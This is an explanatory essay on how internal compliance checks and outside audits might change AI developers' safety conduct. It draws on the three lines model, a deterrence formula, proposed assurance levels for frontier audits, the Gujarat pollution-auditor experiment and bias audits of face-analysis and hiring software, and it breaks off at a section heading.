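# What internal compliance monitoring and external verification contribute to AI safety

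## What the checks are and how they could change a developer's behaviour

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) look for ways their systems could cause harm, write safety rules to prevent it, and check whether their staff follow the rules. Hired experts, government institutes, regulators and occasionally rival developers check some of this work again from outside. Banks, airlines and food producers have had both kinds of checks for decades. AI developers adopted them late, and at first mostly by choice. It is unclear how much difference the checks make. A developer that expects to be checked may behave differently, or it may only keep better records.

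The answer may also depend on the kind of system. A narrow system does only one job, such as ranking job applicants or driving a car, however capable it is. A general-purpose system is an AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, that people can use for many jobs, including ones its developer never thought of. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers.

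### One rule and the people who check it

People use "audit" for nearly every kind of check, so an invented example may help to keep the terms apart. Suppose a developer of a general-purpose model adopts a rule that no version goes to customers until the safety team has tested that exact version for its ability to help someone break into a computer network, and two named managers have signed the result.

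The rule comes out of risk mapping, in which a developer lists and ranks the ways its system could cause harm and assigns a safeguard to each. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions taxonomies of known risks, databases of past incidents and war games as ways to find risks, and simulations as a way to estimate their likelihood and severity. The results typically go into a risk register, a running list of risks, and onto a heat map, a grid that colours each risk by likelihood and severity. At the invented developer, one entry in the register reads "model helps an intruder", is scored as unlikely but severe, and lists the rule as the safeguard.

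The test that the rule requires is an evaluation, which measures what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, the safety team might have the model try to break into fifty practice networks and count how many it gets into. An evaluation provides information about the model, but not about whether anyone ran the test when they should have or read the score.

Compliance monitoring means continuing checks inside a company on whether its staff and systems follow its rules and the law. For example, a script in the release software could compare the version number on the test record with the version number about to ship, and a compliance officer could look into every mismatch.

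Internal audit is a unit inside the company, independent of the managers it examines, that reports to the board on whether controls work. Once a year, its staff might review twenty past releases to check what a script can't: whether the two managers read the result before they signed it, how often someone overrode the version check and who did, and whether the test would have caught a dangerous model.

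External verification is a check of a developer's safety claims or practices by people outside the company. Strictly, to verify is to confirm that a particular claim is true, such as "we tested every version we released last year". An audit is an examination of a system or company against stated criteria, using evidence the public cannot see. An auditor can reach a different verdict from a verifier on the same facts. If the claim is true, a verifier would confirm it, but an auditor who held the test to a decent standard would report that testing on fifty easy practice networks proves very little. Outsiders can also run their own evaluations of the model without examining the company.

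### The three lines

Large companies commonly organise their in-house checks according to the three lines model. Its origins are unclear. Schuett traces the first explicit mention to 2003, probably in a report by Britain's financial regulator or a paper by the economist Roman Kräussl, and says the model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which widespread failures of risk management had helped cause. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, published its own version in 2013 and revised it in 2020 and July 2026.

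The operating teams, which build and sell the product, form the first line and own its risks. In Schuett's sketch of an AI company, responsibility starts with the manager in charge of a product or the senior researcher leading a project. Risk and compliance staff form the second line. They supply expertise and monitor and challenge the operating teams, but they remain part of management. Internal audit is the third line and works for the board. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revised statement lets internal auditors give advice as long as they make no management decisions, and has them report to the board so that they can raise problems without pressure from management.

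The reporting line matters most for a safety rule. The compliance officer and the head of the model team both ultimately report to the chief executive, who may want the launch as badly as anyone and so may not step in if the team head overrules the officer about an untested version. Internal auditors can bypass the chief executive.

Sources disagree about how separate the lines must stay. The IIA's *Statements of Position* ask for safeguards wherever the head of internal audit also takes on second-line work. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), published by a seller of risk-management software, objects that the new texts let internal auditors do much of what risk staff already do, and that safeguards don't resolve every concern about people reviewing their own work. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), in the IIA's board newsletter Tone at the Top, argues that auditors can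 be independent without being isolated, and reports that 80 per cent of the audit and risk professionals in one survey had no shared duties that endangered their independence. Both organisations have an interest in the question, and some of the survey's respondents were the people whose independence is in doubt. Under the invented rule, for example, an auditor who helped design the version check would be a poor judge of whether it works.

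Many companies use the model, but researchers have done little to test it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Yet he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Researchers have studied internal audit by itself somewhat more, and some of their work links it to better prevention and detection of fraud. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Perceived risk is a weak measure, because managers who have just been through an audit have good reason to feel that it helped. Schuett adds that results from banks might not apply to AI companies, because AI companies do more research and their products carry a broader range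 of risks. Proposals for an internal audit unit at frontier developers nevertheless include Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

### What a check can do and how it can go wrong

Suppose an untested version does reach customers. It would be an honest mistake if an engineer adjusted the model the night after the test without realising that this made it a new version. It would be neglect if the head of the model team knew this but had a launch date and released it anyway. Neglect here means a developer's choice to skip a safety measure it knows of or should know of. Because the definition includes "should know", a company can't escape blame by never reading its own rules. It also means that repeated mistakes can become neglect. The first untested release may be a mistake,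 but if the same thing happens three more times and nobody changes the release process, the company is neglecting the problem, even if each engineer was honestly confused.

Checks are most reliable, and perhaps most useful, against mistakes. People don't hide mistakes they don't know they have made, so simply comparing version numbers will catch most of them, and the engineer will usually be glad to be told.

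A check can also inform the board. Without an independent channel, directors rely on the managers who run releases to tell them whether the rule is being followed, and companies have often rewarded such managers for putting profit ahead of caution. A board that hears the rule was overridden eleven times in a year can ask why, or move the launch dates that caused the overrides.

External verification can also help people outside the company decide whether to trust it. A careless developer can publish the claim "we test every version" as easily as a careful one that has spent more on testing. Customers, insurers and governments can't tell the two apart unless someone with access has checked. Even good internal auditors are of limited help here, because they work for the company whose claim is in question.

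The last effect is deterrence, where a developer avoids neglect because it expects the consequences of being caught to outweigh what the neglect would save. Deterrence influences the developer's decision before there is any neglect to find.

Each of these benefits can fail to occur. Probably the most common failure is that people complete the paperwork without changing what they do. For example, the two managers sign every result without reading it. The file is then complete, so an auditor who relies on it reports that the rule is working. A company puts more effort into the file as its reputation comes to depend more on it.

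False assurance can leave people less safe than if nobody had checked. Schuett quotes a criticism of the three lines model by the researchers Davies and Zhivitskaya, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Risk staff may also fail to notice that they see only what the operating teams choose to show them. Outside auditors face a larger version of this problem, because an accurate finding about what they examined can still give a false picture of the company. For example, they might confirm that the public model was tested while staff are using an untested internal version with wider permissions. A customer who cancels her own tests after reading the favourable report is worse off than if she had never seen it.

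The checker may also be captured, meaning that someone with an interest in the result has gained influence over it. Schuett warned in 2023 that senior management can capture internal audit. An outside auditor faces a similar risk if the developer chooses and pays her. Even if her fee doesn't depend on the verdict, the hope of next year's contract is enough to create that risk. Independence rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's annual fees. A specialist auditor of frontier AI would struggle to stay below that threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

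### When neglect pays

Economists would write the condition for deterrence as a comparison of two sums. Let S be what the developer saves by skipping the safety measure, p the probability that someone detects it, and L the total loss if they do: the penalty, the lost sales and the delay while the company puts things right. Neglect pays when

S > p × L

and a check deters when it pushes the right-hand side above the left. Dividing by L gives the same condition in a handier form: neglect pays as long as p is smaller than S / L.

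In an invented example, testing the final version would delay the launch by two weeks, and skipping the test would save the company 2 million dollars. If the skipped test is discovered, the company pays a penalty of 1 million, loses 6 million in sales and loses another 3 million through delay, so its total loss, L, is 10 million. Skipping the test stops being profitable once the probability of detection reaches 2 / 10, or 20 per cent.

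| Invented case (sums in millions of dollars) | S | p | L | p × L | Does neglect pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 10% | 10 | 1.0 | Yes |
| The penalty doubles from 1 to 2 | 2 | 10% | 11 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Detection improves | 2 | 30% | 10 | 3.0 | No |
| Detection improves, but a rival is about to launch | 5 | 30% | 10 | 3.0 | Yes |

Doubling the penalty has little effect in this example, because the penalty is a small part of what the company stands to lose. If the probability of detection stayed at 10 per cent, a legislator would have to raise the penalty from 1 million to more than 11 million to deter the company. Tripling the probability of detection is enough to deter it. But competition can remove that deterrent even when the check is as strong as before. In the last row, a competitor's launch has made two weeks more valuable, and the company is no longer deterred.

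In the formula, p is the probability of discovery as the developer perceives it, so a check has no deterrent effect if the developer doesn't know about it, and a weak check can deter for as long as the developer believes it is strong. Since p also includes discovery by other routes, such as an accident or an employee who talks, an audit only adds to an existing chance of being caught. The decisions are made by managers, whose gains and losses can differ from the company's. For the head of the model team, S may be a bonus and L a reprimand, whatever the company as a whole would lose. A board can penalise individual managers for what an internal audit finds, which is one reason internal audit could matter for deterrence even if no outsider ever reads its reports.

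A check can also be useful without deterring anyone. In another invented example, ten of a hundred releases break the rule, eight by mistake and two through neglect. The check catches six of the eight mistakes before the versions ship, because nobody has tried to conceal them. The managers behind the two neglected releases have altered the test records, and the chance of catching each of them is 10 per cent. With the numbers in the first row of the table, they still gain from neglect, so they carry on as before. Even so, the check reduces the expected number of untested versions that reach customers from ten to 3.8.

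A check that finds no violations may have deterred managers from breaking the rule, or it may have missed violations that occurred. Evidence of deterrence therefore has to come from a comparison, for example between companies that face a strict checker and similar companies that face a lax one.

### How much an outside audit can see

How much an audit raises the probability of detection depends on what the auditors can access and for how long. A January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers uses these factors to define a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level measures how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with a high level of assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

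| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can still miss | Rough cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions through an interface, a limited set of internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | 300,000–600,000 |
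| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's inner workings, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Sloppiness and negligence; results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment | 1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million a year |
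| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, cryptographic checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet | Several million a year |

At AAL-1, auditors would check compliance with the invented rule mostly by reading the company's documents. They would also run some break-in tests of their own on the model, but they would take the company's word that it tests every version. At AAL-2, they would repeat a sample of the company's tests, go through the release checklists, and check whether customers are using the same model the safety team tested. That last check would reveal the engineer's late adjustment. At AAL-3, they would follow releases as they happen. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, and it is based on arms-control treaty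 inspections.

The upper half of the scale, AAL-3 and AAL-4, is still only a plan. In January 2026 the proposal rated AAL-1 as achievable, with early pilots already done, and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if the groundwork was funded. It described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as currently infeasible, with possible dates in early and late 2027 that depend on heavy investment. Its cost figures are also rough guesses. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

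Those two lower levels are much better at catching mistakes and open carelessness than concealed neglect. If a manager skips the test and leaves a gap in the records, an AAL-2 auditor has a fair chance of noticing. A manager who fills the gap with a forged record would probably pass an AAL-1 audit. A heavier penalty does little to deter him, because the audit barely raises his chance of being caught.

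## A field experiment on auditors in Gujarat

No one has randomly assigned auditors to AI developers, so the best evidence on whether audits change conduct comes from other industries. Comparing audited developers with unaudited ones would be weak evidence, because a careful company is more likely to invite auditors and might have behaved well without them. If a lottery decides which companies get the strict auditor, the two groups are alike on average, and a later difference between them is probably due to the auditor. But a lottery needs many companies, and only a handful build frontier models. It also needs an authority that can impose an auditor on a company and an independent way to measure what the auditor should have found.

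*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories, in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers ran it with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

### When the plant pays the auditor

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly audit for plants with a high potential for pollution. A private auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the Board. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

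However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants could shop around for a favourable report, and auditors known for leniency won more business. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about 200 dollars. Plants under the old system paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

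For more than a decade, plants paid for audits that neither they nor the Board believed. The Board considered the reports too inaccurate to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board didn't follow up on the reports, but lost the case.

### What the experiment changed

For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new terms and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new terms, a plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report showed. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.

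In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy, measured by comparing the auditors' readings with the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

The parts of the package support each other. A higher fee alone wouldn't stop an auditor from keeping the money and inventing the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors win work even with back-checks in place. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory costs would have little reason to take samples.

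Back-checks also let the researchers measure dishonesty. Late in the second year, the same colleges checked a sample of plants audited under the old terms, whose auditors didn't expect it. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings in both groups with a second reading of the same pollutant at the same place.

Auditors under the old terms reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke, but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

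| Share of readings | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the limit according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants, within the limit according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Particles, just below the limit (75–100% of it) according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particles, just below the limit according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The percentages for all pollutants are approximate because they are sums of the study's statistical estimates. Under the old terms, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance. The new terms reduced that to about 5 per cent, a fall of roughly 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, and the particle readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

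In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants where they had been assigned at random and faced back-checks, which suggests that the new terms did more than attract honest auditors. The firms seem to have been able to measure pollution properly all along but lacked a reason to do so.

The experiment can't show how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant under the new terms got all of it. There are hints about two parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began. And when back-checks reached plants under the old terms, audit firms that had recently experienced one there began to report more accurately. Both hints are weaker than the main results, because the researchers didn't randomise the timing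 of the bonus and describe the evidence on recent back-checks as tentative.

### From honest reports to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers had pollution measured again at plants in both groups. They left plants that were also in a separate trial of extra inspections out of the comparison. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new terms. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

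The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Plants polluted less, but not many more of them met the limit, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest fifth or so. A plant that goes from twelve times the limit to six halves its pollution but is still breaking the law.

The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because much of the estimate comes from a few plants under the old terms with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also dirty, which seems reasonable.

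Why did a more truthful report lead a plant to release less waste? Nothing in the new terms required it to. The likely explanation follows the condition for deterrence in the previous section, where p is the probability of detection:

1. Under the old terms, a plant could count on a favourable report, so the audit added almost nothing to p. Treating the wastewater properly would have cost money and gained the plant little.
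2. Under the new terms, the plant couldn't replace its auditor, and the auditor risked a contradictory back-check. A dirty plant now had to expect a report that said so.
3. The Board received that report and could order the plant to close or have its electricity cut off. These were not empty threats. In the year before the experiment, about 10 per cent of the plants had lost their utilities at least once.
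4. For some plants, the expected loss was now larger than the cost of cleaning up, so they cleaned up.

The Board's pattern of enforcement explains which plants these were. It responded with a closure warning or a disconnection in less than 10 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found readings up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit.

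Suppose, using invented figures, that one of these severe actions costs a plant 10 million rupees and better treatment equipment costs 2 million. If plants expect honest reports, one slightly over the limit faces an expected loss of at most 1 million, so it does not install the equipment. A plant at twelve times the limit faces an expected loss of about 7 million, so it does. If its auditor told the truth only one time in ten, the expected loss would be 0.7 million, and even the dirtiest plant would not install the equipment.

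The experiment didn't test the role of punishment directly, because both groups of plants faced the same Board. That role is inferred from the match between the plants that risked severe penalties and the plants that cleaned up. Shimshack and Ward (2005) provide supporting evidence from water pollution in the United States. They estimate that a fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the one that paid, apparently because they had learned that the regulator was serious. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Regulators don't hand out fines at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect, but it suggests that a penalty can deter companies that never receive one.

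The Gujarat reform also looks affordable. The researchers put its costs at about 1,300 dollars per plant and its benefits at about 7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive. They measured only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually have started to collude with auditors, as the auditors had with plants. Roughly 30 per cent of plants filed no audit report in a given year under either set of terms, and better auditors can't report on plants that stay out of the system.

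### Whether more visits are enough

A regulator might prefer to send more of its own inspectors rather than change how auditors work. The same economists tested this in Gujarat at the same time and published the results later, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They worked with the regulator to double the rate of inspection at 480 randomly chosen plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly relative to a comparison group of 480 plants.

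The researchers think that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the Board's officials chose where to go, they concentrated on suspected violators. Half the plants received less than one visit a year, while those that officials expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants the Board was willing to punish severely. For a plant slightly over the limit, a higher chance of detection made little difference because being caught had few consequences.

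In simulations based on these data, visits that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That figure depends on the researchers' model of how plants and officials behave, so it is less certain than the finding that doubling the visits did little. The researchers also found that the Board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audit reports could supply some of the information the Board lacked.

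Reminding plants of their duty to meet the limits didn't help either. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that a reminder letter sent shortly before the final survey had no significant effect on pollution or compliance.

Random visits worked better in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that safety inspectors had visited at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives. Workers' compensation insures people hurt on the job, so these figures measure harm and not just paperwork. The researchers found no loss of jobs, wages or sales. They estimated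 that extending the inspections nationwide would save about 6 billion dollars, according to Scientific American's *Job Killer?*, but the estimate assumes that workplaces elsewhere would respond as California's did.

The two studies don't explain why random visits did more in California. One possible reason is that the harms fall on different people. Injuries are expensive for an employer, so the employer may want to know about a faulty guard rail, and an inspection can help by pointing out an honest mistake. A textile plant's wastewater mostly harms people downstream, and the plant's owners gain little from learning how dirty it is unless somebody will punish them. Many of the harms that AI systems could cause would also fall on people outside the company, so the Gujarat result is the more worrying precedent.

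Better targeting might help in the United States too. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* estimates, again from a model, that the federal workplace safety agency could prevent 66 per cent more injuries at the sites it inspects, at no extra cost, if it used statistical predictions to choose those sites.

### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Some companies promise to monitor their own compliance without being required to. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when such promises lead to better conduct, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor compliance record were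 much less likely to follow through.

The first two findings can both be true because surveillance and threats can affect different decisions. A company that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. Even a company that promised willingly can fail to keep its promise if nobody is looking, especially if it suspects that competitors are cutting corners. The study didn't assign surveillance or promises at random, so companies that promised freely may have been more conscientious to begin with.

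Frontier developers made many of their early safety commitments voluntarily, which on this evidence is a good sign, but regulators mostly didn't watch them closely. The poor results for past offenders also suggest that self-policing works least well where it would be most useful, and Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### What carries over to AI

The finding about who chooses and pays the auditor applies most easily to AI, because it doesn't depend on having a fixed limit like the one for pollution. A vague standard even gives an AI evaluator more room to please the developer without saying anything false. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits. They do suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as one surely would with a frontier developer.

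Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI. They worked in Gujarat because two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and expect similar results. A second team of AI evaluators could rerun an agreed test on a saved copy of the same model, which might be more repeatable than sampling smoke. But if the teams design their own tests, they can honestly reach different results. Paying evaluators to match the back-check's results would then push them towards standard tests and away from looking for dangers that nobody has listed. The Gujarat auditors didn't face this problem because their list of pollutants was fixed.

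The plants' response depended even more on the limit. The Board could tell a plant at twelve times the limit from one slightly above it, and it punished them differently. A regulator could do something similar for a narrow AI system with countable errors, but general-purpose models have no comparable limit on overall danger. The regulator would also have to be willing to act against companies far larger than the plants in the experiment, which each reported less than about $2 million in capital.

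A regulator can still set a fixed limit on procedure. The invented rule from the previous section permits no untested releases. If an auditor reports none and a back-checker finds three, the report is false, as in Gujarat. An experiment could measure whether better terms for auditors lead to more honest reports and fewer untested releases. Those results alone wouldn't show that people were safer, because the required test might be a poor one, whereas in Gujarat less waste in the water was itself the benefit.

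California's result depends on harm that is common enough to count. Driverless car crashes might become common enough once there are enough of the cars. The worst harms that people fear from general-purpose models are rare or have never happened, so even an excellent audit scheme could run for years without a visible fall in their number.

The trial of extra inspections has a more practical lesson about choosing what to inspect. An authority could visit every frontier developer, so it would mainly have to choose which decisions to examine at each one. Suppose a developer has made a hundred releases and neglected the safety test in two of them. An auditor who picks twenty releases at random has only about a 36 per cent chance of including at least one of the two. She would do better to start with releases that staff complained about or that went out just before a competitor's launch, and to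 include some random picks so that managers can't predict where she will look.

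## Bias audits of face-analysis and hiring software

Outsiders can often count the errors that narrow AI systems make, much as the auditors in Gujarat could measure pollutants. In 2017, two researchers tested three companies' face-analysis software for bias without asking the companies, and in February 2018 they published the results, naming the companies. All three released more accurate versions within about seven months. But after New York City began requiring employers in 2023 to commission bias audits of the software they use to screen job applicants, the results were very different. A few months later, investigators searched for these audits and found one at only about one employer in twenty.

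### An audit nobody asked for

In 2017, several companies sold software that labelled the person in a photograph as male or female. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three of these products: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. They used the products as any customer could, so they didn't need to get the companies' permission or to see how the software worked.

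The usual test photographs would have hidden the problem. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 per cent of one collection released by the US government, so software that got every one of them wrong could still have scored more than 95 per cent. Buolamwini and Gebru instead assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of the members were women and because skin colour differs greatly between the African and Nordic countries. A dermatologist rated the faces on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men each made up between 21 and 30 per cent of the faces.

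The products labelled 88 to 94 per cent of all faces correctly, but they mislabelled 21 to 35 per cent of the darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for more than 60 per cent of each product's errors.

The researchers repeated the comparison within South Africa to check whether poor photographs from the African parliaments could explain the gap. The South African portraits had consistent lighting and poses and showed people with both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's software made no mistakes with men or lighter-skinned women in this group, but it mislabelled 24 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

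### What the companies changed

In December 2017, the researchers sent the three companies a copy of the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had left out.

| Share of faces mislabelled | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 |
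|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

(Some of the 2018 figures for the three named companies come from subtracting the reported improvement from the earlier error rate.)

IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported that the new software mislabelled only 3.5 per cent of darker women, while outside researchers measured about 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers in which the software was more than 99 per cent confident, whereas the researchers counted every answer. Both figures could be accurate, but a customer who needs a label for every face would get an error rate closer to the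 researchers' figure, and without an outside test would have seen only IBM's.

### How much of the change the audit caused

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit moved the named companies to act. Their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because the named companies were not chosen at random. Also, nobody had run this test on software from the comparison companies, Amazon and Kairos, in 2017, so nobody knows how fast it was improving. In August 2018 it was clearly worse than the named companies' software, but it may always have been worse.

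The two added companies weren't a typical sample either. The researchers picked Amazon after learning that police used its face recognition, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the original audit. Kairos had therefore felt some pressure from that audit, even though it was supposed to represent companies that hadn't.

Errors fell most among darker-skinned women, partly because their error rates had the most room to fall. Microsoft's software, for example, had made no errors on lighter-skinned men to begin with.

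Still, the audit probably prompted much of the change. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and IBM released its version in time for Buolamwini to present the new results alongside the old ones. Because standard test sets contained so few darker-skinned women, a company could have kept improving its scores for years without fixing this weakness. The evidence is weaker for Face++, which said little about the audit in English. Two rounds of testing cannot show how much of any company's improvement would have happened anyway.

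These results are old and do not show how accurate today's products are. IBM left the face-recognition market in June 2020, during widespread protests for racial equality in the United States. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law regulating the technology. Campaigners and members of Congress had cited *Gender Shades* in letters to companies and regulators, and several states and cities had begun to restrict face recognition. The audit probably contributed to the withdrawals, though the protests had much more influence.

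The repairs were also narrow. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person, and found that many were still far less accurate for some groups. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A false match can do more damage than a wrong gender label, because police use face recognition to identify suspects. The remedy could also cause harm, as when IBM tried to improve its data by collecting photographs from the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

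### What New York City requires

An uninvited audit happens only if a researcher chooses to do one and can get access to the product. New York City tried to make audits of hiring software routine through Local Law 144, which was passed in 2021 and enforced from 5 July 2023. The law covers any "automated employment decision tool", defined as software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

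The employer has to commission the audit, even though most employers rent the software from a vendor. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) attributes this requirement to the city's limited jurisdiction, which covers employers in New York but not software developers based elsewhere. As a result, neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the tool's training data or inner workings. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can also leave out data from particular periods if they disclose the omission.

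An auditor counts as independent if she had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool and has no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer chooses and hires her, as the plants did under Gujarat's old terms. The city doesn't approve auditors, whereas Gujarat at least required them to renew a certificate. The law also has no equivalent of the back-checks that got Gujarat's auditors to report honestly.

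### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 300 women and selects 200 of the men and 105 of the women for interview. The selection rate is 50 per cent for men and 35 per cent for women, so the impact ratio for women is 35 / 50, or 0.70. If the tool produces scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares scoring rates in the same way. She repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The combinations matter, as the subgroups did in *Gender Shades*, because a tool can treat women as a whole fairly well but one group of women badly.

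Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, suggests that a practice has a disparate impact, meaning it disadvantages one group, whether intentionally or not. The hypothetical tool would have to pass 120 women instead of 105 to reach that level. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer could publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool, and the city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on an audit's result.

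The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job, and the law doesn't require results by age or disability. Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data (fewer than 14 people in the example), because ratios based on a handful of applicants can be misleading. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

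### How employers can rule themselves out

The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Two companies that rent the same résumé-scoring tool can face different audit requirements. If one gives the score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, the interview 35 per cent and references 25 per cent, it needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. If the other swaps the weights of the score and the interview, it doesn't need one. A candidate might lose the job at either company because of the same biased score. She can't check the weights, because they are internal to the company, and she has no formal way to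 challenge the employer's conclusion about whether it needs an audit.

Some employers surely rely on human judgement as much as they claim, but others have an obvious reason to describe their procedure in a way that avoids the audit. One employer published a bias audit along with a long statement saying it believed the law didn't cover its tool.

### Few audits and little enforcement

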